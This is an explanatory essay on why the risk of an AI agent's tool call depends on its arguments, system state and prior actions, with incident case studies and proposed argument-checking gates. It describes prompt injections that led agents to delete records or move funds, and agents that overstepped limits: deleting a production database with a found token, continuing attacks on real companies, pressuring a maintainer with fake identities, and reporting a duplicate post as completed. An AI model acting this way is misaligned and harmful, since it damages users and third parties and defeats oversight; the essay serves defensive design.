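# Argument-dependent and state-dependent risk in AI agents' tool calls

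## Why does the name of a tool not show how risky a call is?

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out tasks with software tools, which are functions that do things like search an inbox, write a file, delete a database or send a payment. Because tools act on real accounts and machines, an agent's error can lose money or data, while a chatbot's error usually just produces a wrong answer. With many tools, the risk varies from call to call. The same payment function can pay the rent or empty the account, depending on the values the agent passes to it, the state of the account, and what the agent has already done. Anyone who wants to block only the harmful payments needs all of that information before the payment runs, and the function's name provides very little of it.

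Agents' tool use has also shifted from looking up information to changing outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents have already emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases, including one on the cloud platform Railway.

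### From request to action

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in which agents work. A control program, the harness, sends the model the user's request and the earlier calls with their results. The model outputs the next call or indicates that the task is finished. If there is a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

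Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, stress that the model only writes a request in a structured format, which an ordinary deterministic program then carries out. A check can be placed between the request and its execution.

A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments. In send_money(landlord, 1,200), the tool is send_money and the arguments are a recipient and an amount. State means the facts about the account or system when the call runs, such as the balance. History means the calls the agent has already made in the task and their results.

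Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server offers tools and a host, the application the user works in, runs the model and forwards its calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page dated July 2026, defines a call as a tool name and a set of arguments. The same revision removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the protocol no longer links one request to the next. A server that needs to link calls returns an identifier, for example for a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an argument. A string like "bsk_a1b2c3" doesn't show what is in the basket, so a check on the call has to get that information from somewhere else.

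### Four payments of rent

Suppose a tenant lets an agent handle the household bills. Rent is 1,200 a month and the account holds 15,000. When rent is due, the agent proposes send_money(landlord, 1,200), which is routine. Three versions of this payment, each with one change, would be harmful.

| Proposed call | Balance | Earlier that day | Result | What a check must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send_money(landlord, 1,200) | 15,000 | no payment | rent paid once | – |
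| send_money(landlord, 12,000) | 15,000 | no payment | landlord gets ten months' rent | arguments |
| send_money(landlord, 1,200) | 900 | no payment | overdraft of 300, or a bounced payment | state |
| send_money(landlord, 1,200) | 13,800 | agent paid 1,200 an hour ago | rent paid twice | history |

A check that uses only the tool's name gives the same result for all four rows. Adding the arguments lets it flag the call for 12,000, but the other three calls are identical character for character. The account balance is enough to detect the overdraft but not the double payment, because 13,800 covers another 1,200. Detecting the double payment requires the record of the earlier call.

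So the risk of a call is a function of four things:

risk = R(tool, arguments, state, history)

Here R stands for the expected harm if the call runs, which is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The definition holds the user's request fixed. This matters because, as Tiffany and colleagues point out, send_money is appropriate when the user has asked for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week" but is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox.

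The line between state and history is a little artificial, since a complete description of the world's state would include its past. But no check has a complete description, and it gets the two kinds of information differently. A check can log the agent's calls as they happen, but it has to fetch the balance, which may change before the call runs. If the tenant paid the rent by phone, the payment appears only in the bank's ledger, which is part of the state, and not in the agent's history.

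*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a case in which the risk of a call depended on an earlier call. In a test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn, and its first attempt timed out. It listed the recent posts and then published again. The first request was still in flight and took effect at the 90-second mark, so the announcement went out twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. Checking the recent posts was sensible but insufficient, and the earlier attempt with an unknown outcome was a better warning that a retry was risky.

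*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the same pattern with an invoice. The payment goes through, but the acknowledgment never arrives, so the software sends the payment again. The paper also gives an example in which no call repeats another. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Each booking is valid and fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. When the agent cancels the hotel, it is left with a non-refundable flight.

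Tools that don't handle money have the same problem. Adam and colleagues take write_file, a tool that writes text to a given path. Writing to a test file in the project's workspace is fine, but writing to .bashrc, a file of commands that a user's shell runs when it starts, probably is not. In another of their examples, the risk depends on an earlier call. An agent copied a configuration file into a new project, then published the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each call looked harmless, but the file contained a private key, so the second call leaked it. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, but the problem doesn't depend on the model being weak, because the publishing call looks the same whether or not the folder contains a key.

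### Allow, ask or deny

Estimating risk is only half of a check, which also has to turn the estimate into a decision. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a system for running agents on a user's own machine, write that decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the running system and P the policy in force. PROMPT means that the system asks a person. Each rule in the policy has an outcome and conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and it applies only when all three conditions hold. For the tenant, one rule might have the outcome PROMPT when the tool is send_money and the amount is above 1,500, whatever the state.

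Whether Agentao allows a call depends a good deal on the order in which it checks its rules. It first denies whatever its built-in safety checks forbid, then denies any call that could change something if the agent is in read-only mode. It then applies the prohibitions for the current run, the host's own rules, and the presets of the chosen mode, in that order. Because the run's prohibitions come before the host's rules, a broad "allow" from the host cannot override a narrow "deny" written for the task. If no rule matches, Agentao asks for confirmation when the tool is flagged as requiring it, and otherwise lets the call run.

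Even a system that can read arguments and state bases its answer on a property of the whole tool when no rule covers the call. If the tenant's policy has no rule about repeated payments, the second rent payment gets the default answer for send_money.

The function also has no separate input for history. Agentao updates Σ with the results of each round of calls, so a rule could check there for the earlier payment, if someone has written one. Σ describes the running system, not the bank, so the function can consider the balance only if something has fetched it. Jin and colleagues present this as a design and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

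### Labels and lists that cover a whole tool

The simplest alternative is to label each tool once. The schema that Model Context Protocol publishes has four yes-or-no hints for the purpose, which the server supplies with the tool's definition:

- readOnlyHint: the tool does not modify its environment (default: false).
- destructiveHint: the tool may make destructive changes and does not only add things (default: true).
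- idempotentHint: repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect (default: false).
- openWorldHint: the tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does (default: true).

By default, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. An honest developer would mark send_money as not read-only, not idempotent and open to the outside world. The destructive label is probably right too, although one could argue that a transfer only adds a line to a ledger. Whatever the developer decides, the four values are the same for all four rent payments. The idempotence hint comes closest to being useful, because it shows that repeating a payment would send the money again, but it doesn't show whether a given call is a repeat.

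In a March post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the hints as static metadata and notes that a tool such as search_emails "isn't safe or dangerous on its own". The risk comes from the combination of tools. An agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out can be used to steal that data, even if each tool is harmless alone. The post advises developers to rely on deterministic controls for real guarantees. Model Context Protocol still lists whether hints should be able to change from one call to the next as an open question for its working group on the subject.

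Hints can also be false, since someone can publish a tool that deletes files and mark it read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server that provides them.

The labels are coarse, and many tools lack them. Trofimov and Novikov collected definitions of 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. The destructive hint appeared on 65.8% of them, but mostly on tools that were also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started a random sample of servers and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Each of the 194 servers with any tools had labels on all of them (72 servers) or none (122), so whether a tool has a label depends mainly on who wrote the server.

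Host applications also make little use of the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing. Some of these ask the user to confirm the call with or without the hint, and the others ignore the hint.

Better coverage and finer scales would be of limited help. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), annotators use a tool's name and description to assign it one of five levels, from read-only tools at level 1 to large-scale harm at level 5. Irreversible actions belong at level 4, so send_money would presumably be level 4 whether it sends the correct rent or the 12,000. The levels are adequate for their intended use, choosing which tools an agent gets to see before any arguments exist, but not for deciding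 on a particular call.

A read-only label from a trusted server is the most useful kind of tool label. If the label is accurate, no argument can make the tool change anything, such as by paying the wrong amount. A host can then reasonably run the tool without asking the user for approval. But the call can still bring private data or untrusted text into the agent's context, which changes the risk of whatever the agent does next.

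An allowlist, a fixed list of the tools an agent may use, has a more severe form of the same weakness. It must either permit send_money for every recipient and amount or forbid it entirely, which would prevent the agent from paying the rent. Writing a new list for each task removes some of the risk, since a request to summarize an inbox needs no payment tool. But a request to refund last week's sender does need one, and Tiffany and colleagues note that the list then lets the agent send any sum to any account. Limits on the arguments written in advance would not solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the transaction history. Their own system, Sapien, uses rules that can refer to earlier calls and their results.

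### Where dangerous calls come from

Sending the landlord 12,000 does the same harm no matter who or what caused the call, but the cause matters to anyone designing a check because it determines what the check must guard against.

Some dangerous calls are accidental. The agent misreads a result, loses track of the goal over a long task, or fills in a wrong value, such as a number with an extra zero.

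Other risks come from prompt injection. A language model receives the user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider who controls a web page, an email or a calendar entry that the agent will read can therefore plant instructions in it. A fake letter from the landlord with new bank details could be enough to redirect the rent.

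Yao and colleagues tested this with a small note-keeping server. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list included an added instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well, worded in different runs as a note from the owner, a housekeeping rule, an error message or a standard attack text from a benchmark. Four of five low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. These rates are weak evidence about the strongest models. On the version of the server whose only protection was a destructive label, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded. This failure of the label does not depend on how often a model attempts the deletion.

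The third source is recklessness. The agent understands roughly what the user wants and no outsider has interfered, but it treats an obstacle as something to get around. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, then scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. These steps all served the task, but the user hadn't asked for any of them.

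A rule that rejects any payment above 2,000 can stop an agent that adds an extra zero by accident. But an attacker can use injected text to request six payments of 2,000 instead, and a reckless agent might respond to the refusal by looking for another tool that moves money. A rule that works well against accidents may therefore do little against injected text or reckless agents, and testing it only on accidents will make it look more effective than it is.

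### The reference monitor

Operating systems have long had to run programs that may be faulty or under an attacker's control. A standard defence is a reference monitor, a component that sits between the program and everything it can affect and checks each action against a policy. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model's request and the tool. It must meet three conditions, and people building agents have failed to meet each of them.

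Every call must pass through the check. Some of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined check only selected cases. For instance, LobeHub asks the user about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files, but it runs an ordinary delete call to a server the user has added without asking. Agentao's designers insist that calls from plugins, outside servers and subagents take the same route as all other calls.

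The agent must also have no way around the monitor. This is hard to ensure when the agent has a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands. A careful rule on send_money doesn't help if the agent can reach the bank by typing a command, so either the monitor must cover the shell too or something else must cut the shell off from the network.

The monitor must also be outside the model. An instruction in the prompt such as "never pay more than the rent" may well make bad calls rarer, but the model still weighs it against other text, including injected text. A confirmation step also fails if the model can complete it. One version of Yao and colleagues' server rejected calls to delete a note unless they included the argument confirm=true, but the models supplied it themselves. Because the tool's description and its refusal message both named the argument, 127 of 169 attempted deletions of the tax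 records went through even when the injected text did not mention it.

A monitor that meets all three conditions still needs a rule for calls it cannot check. It can fail open, which means letting the call run, or fail closed, which means refusing it. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user, through the host, to confirm. If the host cannot relay the question, the server deletes the database without asking.

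The monitor also checks only the call, not what the tool's code does when it runs. In Adam and colleagues' write_file example, the code writes the file but also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a metrics service, which the tool's description does not mention. The monitor could not detect this from the path or the content. Adam and colleagues propose analysing the tool's code in advance for such effects and having its developer wrap each one in a small sandbox that compares the actual path or network address with the policy at the moment of use.

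## What have incidents shown about arguments, state and earlier actions?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents deleted a company's live database, overwrote a user's files, sent a stranger an entire cryptocurrency holding, paid an attacker from a chatbot's wallet and broke into real companies during security tests. The tools mostly worked as designed, and the harm came from the arguments, the state or earlier actions. A person or program could usually have looked up the fact that made the call harmful before it ran.

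### A production database on Railway

PocketOS, a startup that makes booking software for car rental businesses, kept its database on Railway. It had a live production system and a staging environment for trying out changes. In late April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in staging. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key it was using did not match. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, citing a post by the founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent then tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched the company's code and found an API token, a string that lets a program act with its owner's permissions, in a file unrelated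 to its task. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single volumeDelete request with the ID of a volume. Nine seconds later the production database was gone and, as far as Crane could see, so were its backups.

The same call would have done little damage if it had used the ID of a spare staging volume. But the ID it did use, a string beginning "3d2c42fb", was as opaque as the shopping-basket identifier in the Model Context Protocol example. Railway's records linked the volume to production, and either the agent or a gate (fixed code that checks each call before it runs) could have consulted them first.

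When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and may produce something that is only plausible. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule didn't cover deleting a volume, which isn't a git command, although Cyber Security News describes it as a ban on all destructive commands. The rule was also just text in a prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

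A narrower token would have stopped the call without any check on its arguments. Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four kinds of access. An account token reaches everything the user owns, a workspace token reaches one team's projects, and a user can restrict a project token to one environment. The fourth kind lets an outside app act with permissions the user has granted. The agent had found an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made this the easiest kind to create and did not make the alternatives obvious. (Cyber Security News writes that Railway's command-line tokens have no scopes at all, which is hard to reconcile with this list.) If PocketOS had stored a project token restricted to staging instead, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume, whatever the agent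 had guessed.

Railway also protected against hasty deletions, but only in its dashboard, the web page where people manage their servers. If someone deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, so the user could change their mind. Through the API, the same deletion took effect at once, and the API offered no way to undo it. The API's usual callers were scripts and automated deployment systems, whose authors expect any request with valid credentials to run, and the agent's request had valid credentials. The risk of deleting this volume therefore depended on whether the request went through the dashboard or the API, and that route appears in neither the operation's name nor its argument.

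Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, partly because the API required no confirmation. A confirmation argument alone might not have helped much, because the models in Yao and colleagues' tests readily supplied one themselves. The delay protects better, since it works even when the agent would confirm the action.

The loss was smaller than it first appeared. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and restored a three-month-old backup, while Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Early reports said the reconstruction was expected to take weeks. On April 27 Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane had believed that the backups were deleted along with the volume on which Railway stored them. According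 to Abdelwahab, the old API route extended the deletion to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway keeps further copies off-site for disaster recovery. The final loss depended mainly on whether another copy existed, and neither the agent nor Crane had that information.

Railway has since changed the API to match the dashboard, so every deletion now waits 48 hours and the user can undo it. Railway delays the deletion of backups too, and has promised to make clear how much access each token gives. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects. Those tokens would have helped PocketOS, but Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". A predefined tool for deleting volumes would still accept the ID of the wrong volume.

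### Files moved into a missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in July 2025 while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts what followed, based on Gupta's own analysis. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and sensibly proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded.

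The Windows move command does two different things depending on what it finds at the destination. If the destination is a folder, the command puts the file inside. If nothing exists there, it renames the file to the destination's name. Suppose that the new folder was to be called "archive" and that there were three files to move:

| Call | Effect with the folder missing | Contents that survive |
|---|---|---|
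| move a.txt to archive | a.txt becomes a file named "archive" | a, b and c |
| move b.txt to archive | b.txt takes that name and replaces the first file | b and c |
| move c.txt to archive | c.txt takes that name and replaces the second file | c |

The first move does no lasting harm, because renaming the file again would undo it. The second overwrites the file left by the first, and each further move destroys one more file. The agent's own earlier calls therefore help create the state that makes the later ones dangerous. All three calls would have been correct, with the same arguments, if the folder had existed.

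Gupta attributes the failure to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, meaning that the agent never looked to see whether the folder existed after trying to create it. At any point, a directory listing would have shown that the folder was missing. A gate could have checked for the folder before each move, or recorded that the command to create it had failed and blocked every call that relied on that command.

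When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to reverse its actions. The agent searched for the files in that folder, which had never existed, and reported them lost. Every file but the last was gone. Gupta has not said what the files were worth, but he described the exercise as a simple test of file management, so the damage was probably modest.

This account comes from one user, so the AI Incident Database's entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, describes the events as alleged, though it also links to what Gupta presents as the full log of the session. The model is well over a year old, and current ones may make this mistake less often. But any agent that doesn't first check that the destination folder exists can still lose files to a move command that treats a missing folder this way.

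### Fifty-two million tokens for a stranger

In February 2026 Nik Pash, a software engineer, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and a good deal of freedom. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply into its wallet. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

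Then a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, the Solana network's currency, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and sent him 52 million, everything in the wallet. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the number nearer 53 million, worth about $441,000 at the time.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash traces the mistake to a crash several hours earlier. The agent had produced a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected each new request, and Pash had to start a new session. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw, the framework he was using, normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk and then summarizes the conversation. The crash bypassed the saving step. The agent's personality files and notes survived,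 but they did not mention the 5% holding.

Pash told the new session to catch up by reading the old conversations. The agent learned from them to buy tokens for beggars, but not how much its own wallet held. After buying $300 worth of tokens, it checked its balance, saw 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all. If it had also checked before buying, it would have seen that it already had nearly all of them.

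The numbers fit Pash's explanation better than the simpler one suggested in some press coverage, a misplaced decimal point. At SolanaFloor's valuation, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens. A slip of three decimal places turns that into 36 million, which would have left a large remainder in the wallet, and a slip of four places gives more tokens than the agent owned. This calculation is rough because the price was moving fast, but an agent that mistakes its balance for its purchase will always send the exact balance, which a decimal error would do only by coincidence.

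Pash's account also has weak points. He writes that knowledge of the holding existed only in the dead session, but he also describes the agent reading that session's transcripts, so the agent may have had the information and missed it. He is also an interested party, since the blunder made his agent famous, and SolanaFloor notes that some traders wondered whether it was a publicity stunt. Shortly afterwards the agent posted that it had been trying to send four dollars, which doesn't match either explanation very well. I expect this kind of confusion from a model describing its own actions, so the post is weak evidence either way.

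The missing fact was easy to obtain from outside the model. The blockchain is a public ledger, so any program could have compared the balance before and after the purchase. A program could also have compared the amount with earlier gifts, without using the agent's memory. Every earlier gift had been worth a few hundred dollars, and this one was over a thousand times larger.

The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000. Few people were trading the token, so selling 5% of the supply pushed the price down. Pash could not have sold his holding quickly for $441,000 either, although selling it slowly might have brought in more than $40,000. The publicity then raised the price and brought in trading fees, and by the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held over $300,000. The headline figure of $450,000 therefore overstates the loss, and $40,000 is closer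 to what the agent gave away.

### A public message that became a payment order

Lobstar Wilde misread its own wallet without being attacked, but in May 2026 an attacker exploited the state of a wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, has an agent called Bankrbot that reads posts on X and carries out the transactions they request. Bankrbot automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

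On May 4 Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an outsider's address. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker had posted a message on X with a disguised payment instruction. Grok's public reply restated the instruction in plain language and addressed it to Bankrbot, which treated it as an order from the wallet's owner. The attacker later deleted the message, so descriptions of its wording are second-hand.

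Grok wrote a reply, which is routine for it, and Bankrbot made the dangerous tool call that moved the money. The call showed the recipient and the amount, but both would have been legitimate if the wallet's owner had chosen them. The transfer's history made it a theft, because the instruction had started with a stranger.

The wallet's state also mattered, because a membership token for Bankr's club reportedly widened what the wallet was allowed to do. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent Grok's wallet this token as a gift, which activated the wallet's full transfer powers. CryptoSlate writes only that the attacker found the token in the wallet beforehand. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider changed the wallet's permissions by sending it a token that the owner did not have to accept. A check that relied on permissions recorded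 before the gift would then have been out of date, and one that looked up the current permissions would have found the transfer allowed.

Bankr was in the best position to know all this, because its systems had a record that the order came from Grok's account and its developers knew that Grok repeats what strangers write. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developers left the block out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger one, and account owners can switch off transactions triggered by replies on X. Owners can also restrict which internet addresses and keys can be used to give orders. BeInCrypto presents these restrictions as new, while CryptoSlate says they were already available.

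Estimates of the amount taken range from $150,000 to $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary, gives two different ranges on one page. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds were returned, which would leave roughly $30,000 to $40,000 missing. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept part of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders called it outright theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

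### Security tests that reached real companies

The agents in the first three incidents lacked or misread a fact. In a series of security tests in 2026, Claude models attacked their targets despite having plenty of evidence that the targets were real.

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a review of 141,006 runs had found six in which Claude got into real organizations' systems. A seventh run came to light in August.

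Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, so the name referred to a harmless exercise inside the test network and a real business outside it. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company, and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other outside systems.

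Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by testing it before the exercises began. Two of the affected organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been misinformed. It withdrew that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. When Anthropic's researchers showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of a real system in about 1% of its actions.

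The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with edited evidence. When they added hints that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went on acting outside the test network in about 45% of replays, with or without the hints. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

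The July report described the internal research model's behavior as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped once it recognized that its target was real. The replays also weakened this reassurance, because the model kept going in most of them. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack had more effect on Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when the researchers added them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 that July. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

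In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. During long tasks, an agent's harness periodically replaces the old conversation with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its tool calls. In separate copies, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

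After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The position of the statement may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's finding that a plain statement mostly worked. Anthropic put its statement in the output that the model read immediately before acting, while the AISI researchers put theirs in a summary of earlier work. Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. A user message restating the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. However, the comparison is loose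 because the two teams studied different incidents.

The AISI result has other limits. A real operator would normally put a prohibition in the instructions, not in a summary. The model may also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was simulated, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this did not affect their main findings on Mythos 5.

Of the seven models in the researchers' replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. In a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The low figures for newer Claude models are also uncertain, because these models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment and may have behaved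 better as a result.

The replay is the most worrying of these results for anyone designing a check. A directory listing would probably have saved Gupta's files, because it would have shown that the folder was missing and the agent would have had no reason to overwrite them. Mythos 5, however, could state the decisive fact when asked and went ahead regardless. Giving an agent the right information is therefore not enough, and something outside the model has to act on it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AISI's own tests, that their environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

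### The five incidents compared

In each incident, the harm depended to some extent on arguments, state and earlier actions. Checking the fact in italics would probably have been the easiest way to stop the harm.

| Incident | Argument | State | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS and Railway | *ID of a production volume* | API deleted at once; token covered the whole account | agent took the token from an unrelated file |
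| Gemini CLI | name of the intended folder | *folder did not exist* | command to create the folder had failed |
| Lobstar Wilde | *52 million tokens* | wallet already held 5% of the supply | agent had just bought only $300 worth |
| Grok and Bankr | 3 billion tokens to an outsider | membership token widened the wallet's powers | *order came from a stranger's message* |
| Claude security tests | *address outside the exercise* | internet connection was open | model had already seen signs that targets were real |

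Publicized incidents like these don't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted how many database deletions, file moves and payments agents completed without trouble over the same period. Journalists also have little reason to report near misses, and some victims don't know that anything happened, as was the case for the organizations that Anthropic had to inform.

The security tests do have totals, but the rates vary enormously with the conditions. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, on a hard challenge with open internet access and some safeguards off. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 of 43 runs. None of these figures measures how often an agent that pays bills or manages a database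 will make a ruinous tool call.

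## What can a rule about arguments catch?

A fixed maximum on gifts would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending 52 million tokens to a stranger, even without any information about its wallet or earlier purchases. Such a rule checks only the arguments of a single call. It takes little compute and can stop any call whose arguments alone show that something is wrong.

A gate that applies such a rule intercepts the call before the tool runs and parses the arguments into separate values. It converts these to a standard form, tests them, and either allows the call or refuses it and gives a reason. The standard form matters because the same account number or file path can be written in many ways, which a plain text comparison treats as different.

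### A rule for paying the rent

In the rent example, send_money(to, amount) leaves the currency and the unit unstated. Suppose the bank's real tool also takes a currency, and expects the amount in whole cents. The tenant wants the agent to pay only the landlord and the power company, so a complete rule could be:

```
allow send_money(to, amount, currency) when
    to is the account number of the landlord or the power company
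    and currency is EUR
    and amount is a whole number of cents
    and amount is above 0 and at most 150,000
otherwise refuse, and name the condition that failed
```

Before testing a call, the gate replaces the saved name "landlord" with an account number, removes any spaces from the number and capitalizes the currency code. Three calls then turn out as follows:

| Proposed call | Answer | Reason |
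|---|---|---|
| send_money(landlord, 120000, eur) | allow | – |
| send_money(landlord, 1200000, EUR) | refuse | amount is above 150,000 cents |
| send_money(account in a fake letter, 120000, EUR) | refuse | recipient is not on the list |

The second call has an extra zero and the third comes from a prompt injection, but the rule stops both without any information about their cause. However, the rule depends on the list of saved names. If the agent can edit that list, an attacker can get the agent to change the account number saved under "landlord".

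The rule also depends on everyone using the same unit. If the model enters the rent in euros, as 1,200, the rule will allow the call and the landlord will receive 12 euros. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the rule's author assumes cents but the bank's tool takes euros, the rule allows payments of up to 150,000 euros. No test on the number can reveal the mismatch, because 120,000 is a plausible amount in either unit. Developers can prevent it by putting the unit in the argument's name, such as amount_cents, and by having the gate and the tool use the same conversion code. That code must account for the currency, since the yen has no cents.

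Giving a reason for each refusal helps the agent correct its call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized Qwen models on customer-service tasks, using a gate that either only refused a call or also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With explanations, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that agents later completed after meeting the missing requirement rose from 34 to 48. But an explanation also reveals the limit, which makes it easier to get around by splitting a large payment, unless the total is capped too.

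### Rules written for one task

The tenant can write this rule in advance because both payees are known. A general assistant, however, gets requests that nobody foresaw. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a language for rules about arguments and a method for writing new rules for each task.

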